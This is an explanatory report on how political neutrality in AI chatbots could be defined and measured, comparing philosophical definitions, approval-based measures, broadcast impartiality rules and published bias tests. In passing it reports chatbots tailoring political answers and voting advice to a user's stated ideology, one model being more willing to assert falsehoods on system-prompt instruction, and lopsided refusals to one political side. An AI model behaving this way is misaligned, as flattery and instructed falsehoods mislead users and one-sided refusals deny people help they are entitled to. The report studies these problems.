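What counts as political also changes over time. Fulay and colleagues point out that a factual issue can become politicised, as climate change did, and that a political issue can stop being controversial. An agency that listed "factual" topics in its contracts would have to keep revising the list, and each revision could start a political argument.

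## How political neutrality could be defined

A government that orders a neutral chatbot has to decide what counts as neutral. The US purchasing order calls for neutrality but doesn't specify how to measure it. Researchers have proposed measures, but the same answer can count as neutral under one and not under another. Some measures are based on what the developer intended, some on how the chatbot treats opposing requests, and some on whether people who disagree about politics would all accept the answer.

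### Whether a chatbot can be fully neutral

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that AI can't be politically neutral. They argue that even a neutral chatbot has to treat tolerance and civility as good, which is a value judgement. Moderation is also a political position, and saying nothing tends to help whichever side is stronger. Technical obstacles include the biases of the people who choose the training text and rate the answers. Because a model's word choice is partly random, its answers could also be balanced on average while the one a particular user reads is slanted.

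The point about tolerance is weaker than it looks. In *Liberal Neutrality*, the political philosopher Alan Patten answers a similar objection about states by noting that people are often neutral for non-neutral reasons. The United States might stay out of a quarrel between Denmark and Norway to keep its friendship with Sweden, and it would still be neutral between Denmark and Norway. Likewise, a developer that values tolerance can be neutral between two parties that both accept it. The technical points are harder to answer and matter more to an official who has to decide whether a company has kept its promise.

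Fisher and colleagues propose eight ways developers can approximate neutrality, following the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". For a single question, a model can refuse to answer, give related information without answering, present every reasonable view, or label its own bias. Across a whole system, the developer can treat all users alike, reflect each user's politics, or publish the system's known biases. Across the market, chatbots with different leanings can compete.

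Some of these approximations contradict each other. The chatbots that changed their candidate recommendations to suit each invented Brazilian voter reflected users' politics, so they did not treat users alike. The right approximation also depends on the question. When Fisher and colleagues tested models on political opinions, GPT-4o presented several views 99.3% of the time, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side in about 21% of its answers. But on questions drawn from the UN's declaration of human rights, the researchers wanted a direct answer, which required first deciding that human rights were not up for debate. They counted it against Claude 3.5 Sonnet that it offered several perspectives on these questions 69% of the time.

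### Intentions, procedures and effects

Philosophers developed the older definitions of neutrality mostly for governments, but these definitions apply fairly easily to AI. Neutral intent means that a developer does not shape answers to help one side. Its advantage is that companies are to blame only for what they chose to do. The federal order partly relies on this definition when it bans judgements that developers "intentionally encode".

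Patten objects that defining neutrality by intent counts too many policies as neutral. Suppose legislators make the majority's religion official because they expect this to make the government more effective, not because they think the religion is true. Their aim is neutral between religions, yet hardly anyone would call the policy neutral. A company that tilted its chatbot towards the governing party purely to win contracts would also count as neutral under this definition. It would also be hard for anyone outside the company to prove a political aim.

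A neutral procedure applies the same rules to every case and gives each side an equal chance to be heard. The philosopher John Rawls associated procedural neutrality with values such as impartiality and consistency. A developer might write one set of guidelines for all political topics and recruit raters from every party. People who disagree about the answers can still inspect the procedure. But a fair procedure can produce lopsided answers. If a random sample of users votes on which answer is better, the largest group can win on every topic.

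Neutral effect means that the chatbot leaves neither side better off. It addresses people's greatest fear, that chatbots will shift votes, but it is close to useless as a rule to follow. Rawls thought neutrality of effect "undoubtedly impossible" because institutions such as schools inevitably influence which ideas flourish, according to *Embracing Contradiction* (Dai and Xiao, 2025). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* reports that defenders of state neutrality generally mention this version only to set it aside. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a chatbot that never changed anyone's mind would have to withhold the facts most likely to do so. For example, it couldn't tell a supporter of a tax cut how much the cut would cost if the figure might weaken her support.

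Dai and Xiao recommend reporting all of the conflicting measures, because each captures something that some people mean by neutrality. This makes sense for a researcher comparing models, but it would not help an agency decide whether a vendor has broken its contract, since the vendor could pass four measures and fail three.

### Refusing to answer

A chatbot that declines every political question favours nobody in what it says. Fisher and colleagues rate refusal well on safety, clarity and fairness but poorly on usefulness and on users' freedom to get the information they want. A refusal could keep members of a minority from learning their rights. If a model refuses requests from only one side, its refusals are politically biased.

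Half-refusals can be worse than full refusals. In February 2024, someone asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more. Gemini replied that both were bad and that it was up to each person to decide, Hall recounts in *AI's Political Architecture*. Google quickly fixed the answer, but under a rule that rewards a model for never taking a position, the original answer would have counted as a success.

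### Equal treatment of matching requests

Patten proposes neutrality of treatment, under which a state gives rival ways of life the same help or hindrance and doesn't try to equalise the results. He imagines a local authority that opens a field to any team sport. Many residents want to play softball, but too few want to play cricket to ever make up a game. The authority has treated both groups alike, even though only the softball players benefit much.

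For chatbots, the closest equivalent to political neutrality is even-handedness: giving equally good help with matching requests from opposite political sides. A speech in favour of more immigration should be as well written as a speech against it. Testers can apply this rule without knowing the correct immigration policy, and some companies have built automated tests around it.

The rule works badly when requests match in form but the evidence behind them doesn't. It would entitle someone who wants an essay arguing that vaccines cause autism to help as persuasive as someone who wants the opposite essay would get, although the first essay would mislead its readers. Comparing people raises a similar problem. Fisher and colleagues say that a uniformly neutral system would express similar feelings about Donald Trump and Barack Obama, but the two men did different things in office. A model could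 also be equally unfair to both and still count as even-handed.

### Whether readers see a slant

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford, define an answer as slanted to the extent that readers think it favours one party. They put 30 contentious questions to 24 language models and showed Americans the answers side by side without naming the models. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations from 10,007 people.

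Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that users saw most of the models as left-leaning. On 18 of the 30 questions, they saw a left slant in nearly all the answers. Republicans saw this slant in models from all eight companies tested, and Democrats saw it in models from seven. The perceived slant of OpenAI's models was four times that of Google's. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, users saw less bias and thought the answers were better.

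One question was whether to keep or abolish the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba argued for abolition, saying that life is always valuable, and did not mention victims' families or deterrence. Readers placed its answer on the left. A neutral answer from a Google model gave strong arguments for both positions and noted that American states remain divided. Few people would disagree with these judgments. The dispute is also mainly about values, so readers probably were not mistaking plain facts for left-wing opinions.

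Hall relies on perceptions because they determine whether people will trust AI on politics. He also found that Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers without a slant above slanted ones, even those that leaned their own way. But he accepts that readers can perceive an accurate answer as biased and a false one as neutral. His measure therefore works much better for disputes over values, such as the death penalty, than for disputes over facts, such as vaccines.

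Averaging can also hide disagreement. If Republicans think an answer leans strongly left and Democrats think it leans equally far right, the average is zero, just as it would be if nobody had noticed any slant. The researchers also reported each party's ratings separately, which shows the disagreement. Separate ratings can't show which party is right, though, and psychologists have repeatedly found that people with strong views tend to see even-handed news coverage as hostile to their side.

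The ratings can become outdated quickly. Hall reports that in a second run in late summer 2025, readers judged Grok the most left-leaning of the major models, despite Musk's dislike of "woke" AI. *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026) describes a Washington Post test that used a different standard, checking whether chatbots gave balanced answers on controversial subjects. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both perspectives 93% of the time, while GPT-5.5 gave the most skewed answers.

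### Approval from both sides

An answer can seem free of slant and still be useless, as a refusal usually is. In Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, the computer scientist Jonathan Stray called for a clear definition that developers could use. He and his colleagues published a full version in May 2026. On their definition, the neutral answer to a controversial question is one that people on both sides approve of as much as possible and about equally. They call it the maximum equal approval answer. For a user's question *x*, it is

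arg min *f*(*s*₁(*x*, *y*), *s*₂(*x*, *y*)), taken over all answers *y* in *P*(*x*)

Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two sides' approval scores for answer *y*, and *f* measures how unequal they are. Stray and colleagues used the difference |*s*₁ − *s*₂|. "Arg min" means the answer that makes this difference smallest. *P*(*x*) is the Pareto frontier, the set of answers for which no alternative pleases one side more without pleasing the other less. This restriction keeps the formula from selecting an answer that both sides dislike equally.

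Suppose a user asks about raising taxes on the wealthy, and a developer tests four answers on supporters and opponents of the idea. The approval rates in this example are invented.

| Answer | Supporters approving | Opponents approving | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: mostly argues for the tax | 90% | 56% | 73% | 34 points |
| B: makes a good case for each side | 70% | 68% | 69% | 2 points |
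| C: vague about both sides | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| D: mostly argues against the tax | 48% | 84% | 66% | 36 points |

Answer A has the highest average approval, so a company that only wanted to please as many people as possible might choose it. Answer C has no gap, but it is not on the frontier because both groups prefer B. B has the smallest gap of the remaining three answers, so it is the neutral one. Its average approval is four points lower than A's, but approval among opponents of the tax is 12 points higher.

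To test the definition, Stray and colleagues chose 20 issues on which Americans disagree about values, such as abortion and gun control. They took 200 questions, some calm and some angry, from Reddit posts and collected eight answers to each. Five were the ordinary responses of GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT 5.4 also wrote one answer for each side and a "balanced" answer with a short paragraph for each side. The 7,434 American participants each gave their position on four issues and read one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. They rated each answer on seven statements, such as "I approve of this AI response", which produced 208,152 ratings.

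The balanced answer was the most neutral of the eight on 60% of the issues, and no other answer was the most neutral on more than 15%. On a scale from 0 (strongly disagreeing with "I approve") to 1 (strongly agreeing), it scored 0.68 with the more conservative side and 0.69 with the more liberal side. Answers written for a participant's own side scored only slightly higher, at about 0.75. This suggests that most people would not abandon a balanced chatbot for a partisan one.

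| Ordinary answers from | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama Maverick | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Grok's scores look the most neutral if only the gap between the two sides matters. But on 95% of the issues, another answer did better than Grok's with one side without doing worse with the other, so Grok resembles answer C in the example. Its scores are also nearly equal only on average, with large swings towards liberals on abortion and towards conservatives on deportation.

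The study shows less agreement than its summary suggests. Stray and colleagues say that every issue had an answer with "high rates of approval" from both sides, meaning scores above 0.60. On their scale, 0.50 is the midpoint and 0.75 means "agree", so 0.60 is closer to indifference than to approval. Some issues were also harder to balance. On abortion, conservatives' approval fell by 26% when they read the balanced answer instead of one from their own side. One participant objected to the balanced answer on school vouchers, writing, "There are not two sides of this coin".

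### Truth, fringe views and power

The most obvious objection is that people can approve of something false. Stray and colleagues chose questions about values partly for this reason. They also expect each side to object to misleading arguments from the other, which would push answers towards the facts. That may work when one side knows the argument is misleading, but it would fail on a falsehood both sides believe. They leave the question to future research.

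The method also needs a list of sides. One solution Stray discusses is to represent any sufficiently large group with similar views. If a chatbot has room for four positions in a country of 1,000 people, every like-minded group of at least 250 would get a place. The article *The AI changed my mind. Should it?* compares Stray's idea to Wikipedia's policy on neutrality, but Wikipedia weighs a view by how prominent it is in reliable sources, regardless of how many people hold it. A popular conspiracy theory could therefore get a paragraph under the population rule and only a sentence, or nothing, on Wikipedia.

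Stray and colleagues accept this consequence. They argue that a view with enough supporters to cause a real controversy is no longer fringe, and that people shut out of democratic debate may turn against democracy. They would make exceptions for cases such as incitement to violence.

Another objection is that equal approval is unfair when one side has much more power. Proponents of equal approval reply that the rule gives small and large groups equal weight, that openly favouring one side would drive the other away, and that people often dispute which side is more powerful. The first reply answers the objection for small minorities, but not for a large group with little power.

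### Rules written by experts

Editors and civil servants have long worked to written standards of impartiality, and an AI evaluator can use similar ones. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) presents a decision procedure that Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, built from interviews with experts in fields such as journalism, law and intelligence. Its co-authors include Hall and Fisher, who also worked on the other approaches.

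The procedure first sorts the user's request into a type and then applies the rules for that type:

- If the user asks the model to argue for a position, doing so is neutral and refusing is a failure.
- If the question contains a false premise or an insult, the model should correct it without swinging too far the other way.
- If the user asks what ought to happen, the model should present the options fairly and not steer.
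- If the model calls a subject complex, it must show real complexity and not use the word to cover a one-sided answer.

These rules also count treating strong and weak evidence as equal as a failure, so they work much better for the vaccine question than a survey of readers would. They also conflict with some government orders. A chatbot that obeyed Brazil's electoral court by refusing to make the case for a candidate would fail Forum AI's rule on requested arguments.

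The weak point is sorting questions into factual ones and ones open to debate. An evaluator who treats "Is voter fraud common?" as factual will expect a direct answer, while one who treats it as debatable will expect several views. Two experts who independently applied the finished rules to about 160 answers reached a reliability score of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Forum AI had set a minimum of 0.67. The experts agreed less about which way the failing answers leaned, scoring 0.65, which matters if a government wants to punish left-wing bias in particular.

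Goldfarb and colleagues do not claim their definition is the best, and acknowledge that an equally qualified panel might have set different standards. Forum AI keeps its test questions secret so that developers can't train their models to pass. That is sensible for a private evaluator, but a company that lost a government contract over the result would want to see the questions.

### Wikipedia's rule and the Grokipedia audit

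Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy requires articles to represent the significant views in reliable sources fairly and in proportion. This lets editors leave out fringe theories without deciding every dispute for themselves, but much of the argument then shifts to which sources are reliable. Musk has called Wikipedia an extension of "legacy media propaganda", and in October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok, as a more neutral alternative.

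*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, July 2026) compared 1,394 pairs of articles about politicians who had served in government. The researchers turned Wikipedia's neutrality policy into eight requirements, including proportional coverage, no side-taking, a clear line between facts and opinions, and impartial language. Grok, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral then rated each article from "strongly biased against" its subject to "strongly biased in favor". To look for patterns, the researchers used existing expert ratings of each politician's party on nine subjects, such as economic policy and equality for gay people.

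The AI judges rated Grokipedia's articles as biased 39% of the time and Wikipedia's 29.7%. All four judges, including Grok, rated Grokipedia as more biased, though the difference was smallest in Grok's ratings. Grokipedia's articles were more positive about politicians from economically right-wing parties and more negative about those from socially liberal ones. Wikipedia's were more positive about politicians whose parties supported gay rights and immigration, but politics explained only about 6% of the variation in its articles' ratings, compared with 22% for Grokipedia.

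The four AI judges had very different standards. DeepSeek called 87% of the articles neutral and Claude only 25%, and all four gave the same rating less than a quarter of the time. The comparison between the encyclopedias is therefore more trustworthy than either percentage. An AI that reads only the article also probably can't tell whether it covers views in proportion, because it would need to know what the sources say.

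Vlahos and colleagues worried that a definition borrowed from Wikipedia might favour Wikipedia, so they removed it and repeated the test on 100 pairs of articles. About 86% of the ratings stayed the same. This resolves the concern about wording, but it also suggests that the judges mostly used a notion of neutrality they already had. They may have learned part of it from Wikipedia, a common source of training text. Nobody has yet checked their ratings against those of human readers.

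### When broadcasters had to be impartial

Governments have enforced standards like these before, on radio and television. The US Fairness Doctrine, which took effect in 1949, required stations to cover controversial public issues and to give contrasting views a reasonable opportunity to be heard, though not equal time. The justification was that frequencies were limited, so the market could not guarantee listeners access to every important argument. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licensed the stations, judged complaints after a broadcast.

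The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the FCC's fairness doctrine in *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969). A preacher had attacked the journalist Fred Cook on a Pennsylvania radio station, and the FCC told the station to give Cook free time to reply. The Court reasoned that listeners' rights mattered more than broadcasters' because frequencies were scarce. Five years later, in *Tornillo*, it refused to let Florida impose a similar duty on newspapers. A chatbot doesn't need a scarce frequency, so American courts would probably treat it more like a newspaper than a broadcaster.

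The doctrine did some good. In 1967 the FCC decided that stations carrying cigarette advertisements also had to broadcast warnings about smoking, and Americans smoked less per person while the warnings ran. But politicians also abused it. Fred Friendly, a former president of CBS News, reported in the 1970s that Democrats had organised fairness complaints in the 1960s to wear down right-wing stations, and that the party had supported Cook's work. Many stations seem to have avoided controversial subjects, since a station that ignored an issue was less likely to face demands for airtime. In 1987 Congress tried to write the doctrine into law, but President Reagan vetoed the bill. The FCC stopped enforcing the doctrine later that year, arguing partly that Americans now had plenty of other sources.

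Britain has required "due impartiality" from commercial television since the 1950s, but not from newspapers. The regulator, Ofcom, says "due" means appropriate to the subject and the type of programme, so broadcasters don't have to give every view equal time. On major controversies, they must include a wide range of significant views and give each one due weight. Ofcom usually acts on complaints after a programme airs, and it can fine a broadcaster or take away its licence.

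The word "due" helps prevent false balance. In 2017 the former chancellor Nigel Lawson said on BBC radio that average world temperatures had fallen slightly over the previous decade. Ofcom found that the BBC had broken Ofcom's accuracy rules by leaving false claims about the climate unchallenged. In 2019 Ofcom fined the Russian state channel RT £200,000 for one-sided coverage of subjects such as the war in Syria, and the courts upheld the decision.

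A flexible standard also leaves room for mistakes. In 2025 the High Court overturned two Ofcom rulings against the channel GB News over programmes presented by the politician Jacob Rees-Mogg, because Ofcom had misapplied its distinction between news and current affairs. GB News could at least contest those rulings with a recording that everybody could watch. A regulator applying due impartiality to chatbots would be judging answers that vary from one user to the next, and would see only those that users reported or its own staff had prompted.

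## How neutrality is tested and where the tests fail

US agencies may ask AI vendors for the results of political bias tests, but the White House memo on purchasing doesn't explain how to run one. Companies and researchers have built several tests that an agency could use. These are useful for some purposes, but their results depend heavily on the questions, the language and the judge. A model that looks neutral in one test can look strongly partisan in another.

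### Running a test

An agency that wants a chatbot to answer questions from the public should test the exact setup it plans to use. The same model may answer differently with another system prompt, with web search switched on, or through the programming interface that businesses use instead of the public app.

The agency then chooses political topics and writes prompts about them. To test even-handedness, it needs matching requests, such as one for an essay supporting a higher minimum wage and one for an essay opposing it. People also ask chatbots for summaries, jokes and opinions, so the agency should cover several kinds of task. It should also word each request in several ways.

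Chance affects every score, but its effect shrinks as the number of prompts grows. If a model treats 90% of all possible pairs evenly, a test of 100 pairs will usually give a score between 84% and 96%. With 1,350 unrelated pairs, the range narrows to about 88% to 92%. Pairs on the same topic are related, so the uncertainty is somewhat larger.

A judge then scores the answers against written criteria. Most large tests use another AI model as the judge because people take a long time to read thousands of essays. The agency also sets a pass mark, which it should do before it sees any results. Otherwise, it could choose a number that suits a vendor it already prefers.

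### Anthropic's matched requests

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test of this kind, with 1,350 pairs of requests covering 150 topics and nine types of task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers mainly on even-handedness, meaning whether both requests in a pair got help of similar depth, engagement and evidence. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. The grader also recorded how often answers acknowledged the opposing view and how often the tested model refused.

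Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed on 97% of pairs, Grok 4 on 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 94%, GPT-5 on 89% and Meta's Llama 4 on 66%. Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their system prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Claude's prompt included instructions to be even-handed. GPT-5 might have scored higher with similar instructions, although Gemini scored highest without any.

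The score for acknowledging the other side is harder to interpret, because someone who asks for a persuasive essay may not want objections in it. Opus 4.1 acknowledged the other side in 46% of its answers and Grok 4 in 34%. A model that added objections to every conservative essay and to no liberal one would score 50%, higher than any model Anthropic tested. The even-handedness score should detect that bias, so it is better to read the two scores together.

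Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) gives newer results from the same test. Without a system prompt, Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% for even-handedness, compared with 94.9% for Mythos 5, and the refusal rate fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The even-handedness score rose mainly when users asked for funny stories with a political point or asked the model to persuade them of something. With 1,350 pairs, a difference of 3.4 points is probably too large to be due to chance.

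The same document reports that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than recent Claude models to assert falsehoods when a system prompt told it to and the harm seemed low. A model can therefore become more even-handed but less reliable about facts, so an agency would need to test accuracy separately.

### OpenAI's charged questions

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that varies how heated a question is. It uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, and each topic has five versions, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. The neutral question about the US border is about its role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The most conservative version opens with the claim that the country is being invaded, and the most liberal one includes a complaint about "racist border militarization".

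GPT-5 thinking, a version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers, scored each response from 0 to 1, where 0 means no bias. It looked for five faults:

- dismissing the user's political view
- amplifying that view
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering only one side when the user had not asked for that
- refusing without a good reason.

On OpenAI's bias test, the older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote as a guide scored above zero. Bias was rare on neutral questions and moderate on charged ones, and charged liberal questions produced more biased answers than charged conservative ones did. OpenAI does not appear to have published scores on this test for its 2026 models.

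OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users showed any political bias. That is a share of all answers, and most people ask ChatGPT about recipes, code or homework. If 1% of all answers concerned politics, the estimate would allow bias in up to 1% of the political ones; if only 0.1% did, it would allow bias in up to 10%. OpenAI would need to publish the share of political questions to show which is closer.

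MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative campaign group, objected that it got biased answers from ChatGPT with two entirely neutral prompts. In one, it asked for a one-word answer on whether Republicans or Democrats were more responsible for that year's government shutdown. The wording favours neither party, but it requires ChatGPT to pick one to blame, which is a different task from explaining the shutdown. The group is right that bias can appear without provocation, but two prompts can't show how often it does, and OpenAI's test does include neutral questions.

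### A gap of eight points

Refusals are the easiest kind of unequal treatment to count. If an agency gives a model 100 matched pairs of conservative and liberal requests, and the model refuses 10 of the conservative requests and 2 of the liberal ones, the gap in refusal rates is 8 percentage points.

This gap could be due to chance. If the model were equally likely to refuse either side, and never refused both halves of a pair, it would split 12 refusals at least this unevenly about 4% of the time. An agency that tested 25 unbiased models, each with 12 refusals, should expect about one to show a gap this large. An agency should therefore repeat the test with new prompts before accusing anyone.

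A small gap can also hide a bad model, as these invented results show.

| Model | Conservative requests refused | Liberal requests refused | Gap | Pairs with equally good help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 8 points | 85 |
| B | 100 | 100 | 0 points | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 points | 40 |

Model B refuses every request, so it has no gap in refusal rates between the two sides, but it is useless. Model C never refuses, but in most pairs it writes a much better essay for one side. A buyer who looked only at the gap would reject Model A, which is probably the best of the three. The agency therefore needs the refusal rate for each side, the gap between them and a measure of quality. An overall refusal rate is not enough, because a rate of 5% could consist entirely of refusals to one side.

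The choice of topics can change the result even more. Suppose 10 of the 100 pairs concern immigration, and on those Model A refuses nine conservative requests and one liberal request. On the other 90 pairs it refuses one request from each side. If the agency drops immigration from the test, the gap in refusal rates is zero. If it makes immigration half of the test and the model refuses at the same rates on each topic, the gap is 40 points.

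Opposite biases on different topics can also cancel out. If Model A refused nine liberal requests about guns and one conservative request, the combined gap for immigration and guns would be zero, although users on both sides would have good reason to complain. Reporting each topic separately avoids this problem.

No choice of topics is obviously correct. OpenAI took many of its topics from the main American parties' platforms, which leaves out issues that neither party emphasises. Anthropic counts every topic equally but suggests that an ideal test might give more weight to those the public cares about most. Such weighting would make the test more relevant, but the weights would have to change with the news, and scores from different years would no longer be comparable.

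### The same companies' models in four tests

Other testers have reached very different conclusions about models from the same companies. In June, Schaul (2026) reported the Washington Post's test of balance, modelled on the earlier study of perceived slant, in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, according to AInauten's summary of the same title. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 43% and presented both sides in the other 57%, The Decoder reported. Even Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab says it built on conservative principles, gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones.

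The Post limited answers to 30 words. Gemini's answers show that this is enough for one argument on each side. But the limit forces a model to leave things out, and a model that would have given the other side in a second paragraph gets no credit.

*Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), from a team led by Chalmers University of Technology, tested six models with 77 writing tasks on 107 issues from Sweden's autumn election. The team sorted about 148,000 texts by whether they supported, opposed or stayed neutral on each proposal, then compared them with the parties' positions. GPT's texts were mostly neutral, and only Grok stood out, on migration, crime and gender. Being in the middle overall is limited evidence of neutrality, because a model could get there by siding with the left on taxes and the right on crime.

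The most extreme results came from a test on the American midterms, in which the research studio Convovo told two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races and not to "hedge, waffle, or list both sides". Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). These choices did not simply follow local partisanship, since GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

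| Test | Task | OpenAI's model | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2025 | Help both sides | 89% even-handed | 96% even-handed |
| Schaul, June 2026 | Answer in 30 words | Nearly always left-leaning when one-sided | Left-leaning more often than right-leaning |
| Chalmers University of Technology, October 2026 | Write about Swedish issues | Mostly neutral | Stood out on migration, crime and gender |
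| Bot Mutiny, October 2026 | Name a candidate | Democrat, 97% | Republican, 92% |

The testers used different versions of the models, which explains some of the differences in their results, but the tasks also measure different things. A model can write equally good essays for both parties and still pick the same party every time someone forces it to choose. An agency that wants help with drafting should care more about the essays, while an election regulator should care more about the choice.

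OpenAI replied that Convovo had used the developer interface and that the results don't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. This is a fair point about ordinary users, but an agency that builds its own service might well use that interface. The models Convovo tested also searched the web, which OpenAI's own test leaves out. Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of its answers, so its sources may have influenced which candidates it chose.

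### Political-compass scores

Many early studies gave chatbots a questionnaire designed for people. The best known is the Political Compass, which has been online since 2001. It asks people how much they agree with 62 statements and places them on two scales from −10 to +10, economic left to right and libertarian to authoritarian. Maxim Lott runs a website that quizzes AI models every day, and this test is one of its quizzes.

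In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (September 2026), Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues examined how much test results depend on how the questions are asked. They tested eight models from the Gemma and Qwen families in 14 languages, sampling 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer format, order of options and other details for each model. Most models leaned left and libertarian on average, but the instructions, language and answer format changed the scores considerably. Asking a model to explain itself before choosing an option also changed them.

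The researchers also worked out the questionnaire's secret scoring formula by submitting 372 random sets of answers to the website. Only 18 statements affect the economic score, and switching from one extreme answer to the other on one of them moves that score by about 1.1 points on average. Another 43 affect the social score, by about half a point each, and one statement affects neither.

A model that answers at random will average zero on both scales over many attempts and so look perfectly centrist, though in a single attempt it will typically miss the centre by about two points on the economic scale. A model that agrees with everything can end up near an edge. The smallest models in the study scored near the centre, and Debevc and colleagues warn that this may mean they weren't responding to the content of the statements. An agency that required a score close to zero could therefore approve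 a model that had not understood the questions.

These were fairly small models, and larger ones may answer more consistently. But even with better models, the questionnaire's centre would not be neutral in any general sense. A position that counts as moderate in one country can be radical in another, and some of the issues people argued about in 2001 are no longer debated.

### Changing the language

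Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave the Political Compass test to five models in English, Spanish and French, four times in each language. When they switched from English to another language, the more left-wing model became the more right-wing one in four or five of the ten possible pairs, depending on the scale and the language. Some of these pairs had very similar scores, so a small shift was enough to reverse their order. The general pattern held with new translations of the test, but the size of particular shifts changed, and sometimes their direction did too.

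Not every study finds a language effect. Levy Yeyati and colleagues cite work by Weeber and others that used 239 statements from voting-advice websites in five Western European languages and found hardly any differences between languages. Weeber's team first kept only the six of 15 models that met its standards for robustness, so some of the language effect in other studies may come from models that are unstable in general.

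*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger experiment that did not use questionnaires. Eleven models wrote a total of about 74,000 passages on 14 topics in 16 languages. For each topic and language, each model wrote passages for one side, for the other side, and from a neutral standpoint. The study then measured where the supposedly neutral passages fell between the two sides. If a model's neutral passages about immigration resembled its passages in favor of immigration, they would fall nearer that side.

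Language accounted for 62% of the systematic differences between these positions, topic for 26% and the choice of model for only 12%. No language moved the answers in the same direction on every topic, so a tester can't correct for language by adding a fixed number of points.

All the systematic differences together made up 12% of the total variation. The other 88% came from differences between passages on the same topic in the same language, mostly because the researchers had worded the requests differently. Running the same prompt many times is therefore a poor substitute for writing many prompts. The measure matched human judgements of individual passages only loosely, though it did better on averages for whole topics. The models also all received the same translations, so some of the language effect may come from particular phrases.

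An American agency that serves Spanish speakers would be unwise to rely on an English test. Levy Yeyati and colleagues say that regulators, researchers and public benchmarks check political content almost entirely in English, which gives companies a stronger reason to fix problems in English. They did not observe how companies divide their efforts. Users who speak only one language can't easily discover differences between the answers in different languages, because they see only their own.

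### Answers that follow the user

Most tests rest on the assumption that a model has a political position. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether that position changes with the person asking. The researchers asked ten models about ten topics from American, British and Australian politics, changing one kind of political signal at a time.

The smallest change was to a single loaded term, such as "illegal immigrants" instead of "undocumented migrants". This reversed the side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs among the seven models with public weights, and in 4.2% among the three closed commercial models. Across all ten, it moved answers by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale, towards the side that uses the term. Building a political assumption into the question moved answers by 1.14 points, but this result is harder to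 interpret because the assumptions differed in content, and a model may agree with two different claims without contradicting itself.

The researchers also gave the models descriptions of invented users. The answers became more liberal when the user was described as liberal and more conservative when the user was described as conservative. Stated ideology had a larger effect than race, gender, age or education. The chatbots that changed their voting advice for different invented Brazilians may have been adapting to the user in the same way.

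A model that flatters everybody can score close to 100% for even-handedness on matched requests, because it will write an enthusiastic essay for each side while telling each user that they were right. OpenAI's test is better here because it counts amplifying the user's view as a fault. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly agree on what a good answer looks like, but a model could do well on one company's test and badly on the other's.

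Developers and users can also deliberately shift a model's answers. In *Political Plasticity*, Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 yes-or-no questions about economic and personal freedom and tried to push models left and right. System prompts with instructions to take a left-wing or right-wing position had little effect on most models. Adding four political questions with slanted answers to the user's message worked much better, especially on newer and larger models and on economic questions.

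The weak effect of system prompts seems to conflict with Grok's history in 2025, when a few new lines in its system prompt changed many of its political answers. The most likely explanation is that most of the models in this part of the study were small or old. Two newer ones, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, responded strongly to system prompts. Anthropic also found that system prompts can substantially affect Claude. An agency should therefore repeat its test whenever the vendor changes the system prompt, even if the model stays the same.

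### Bias in the judge

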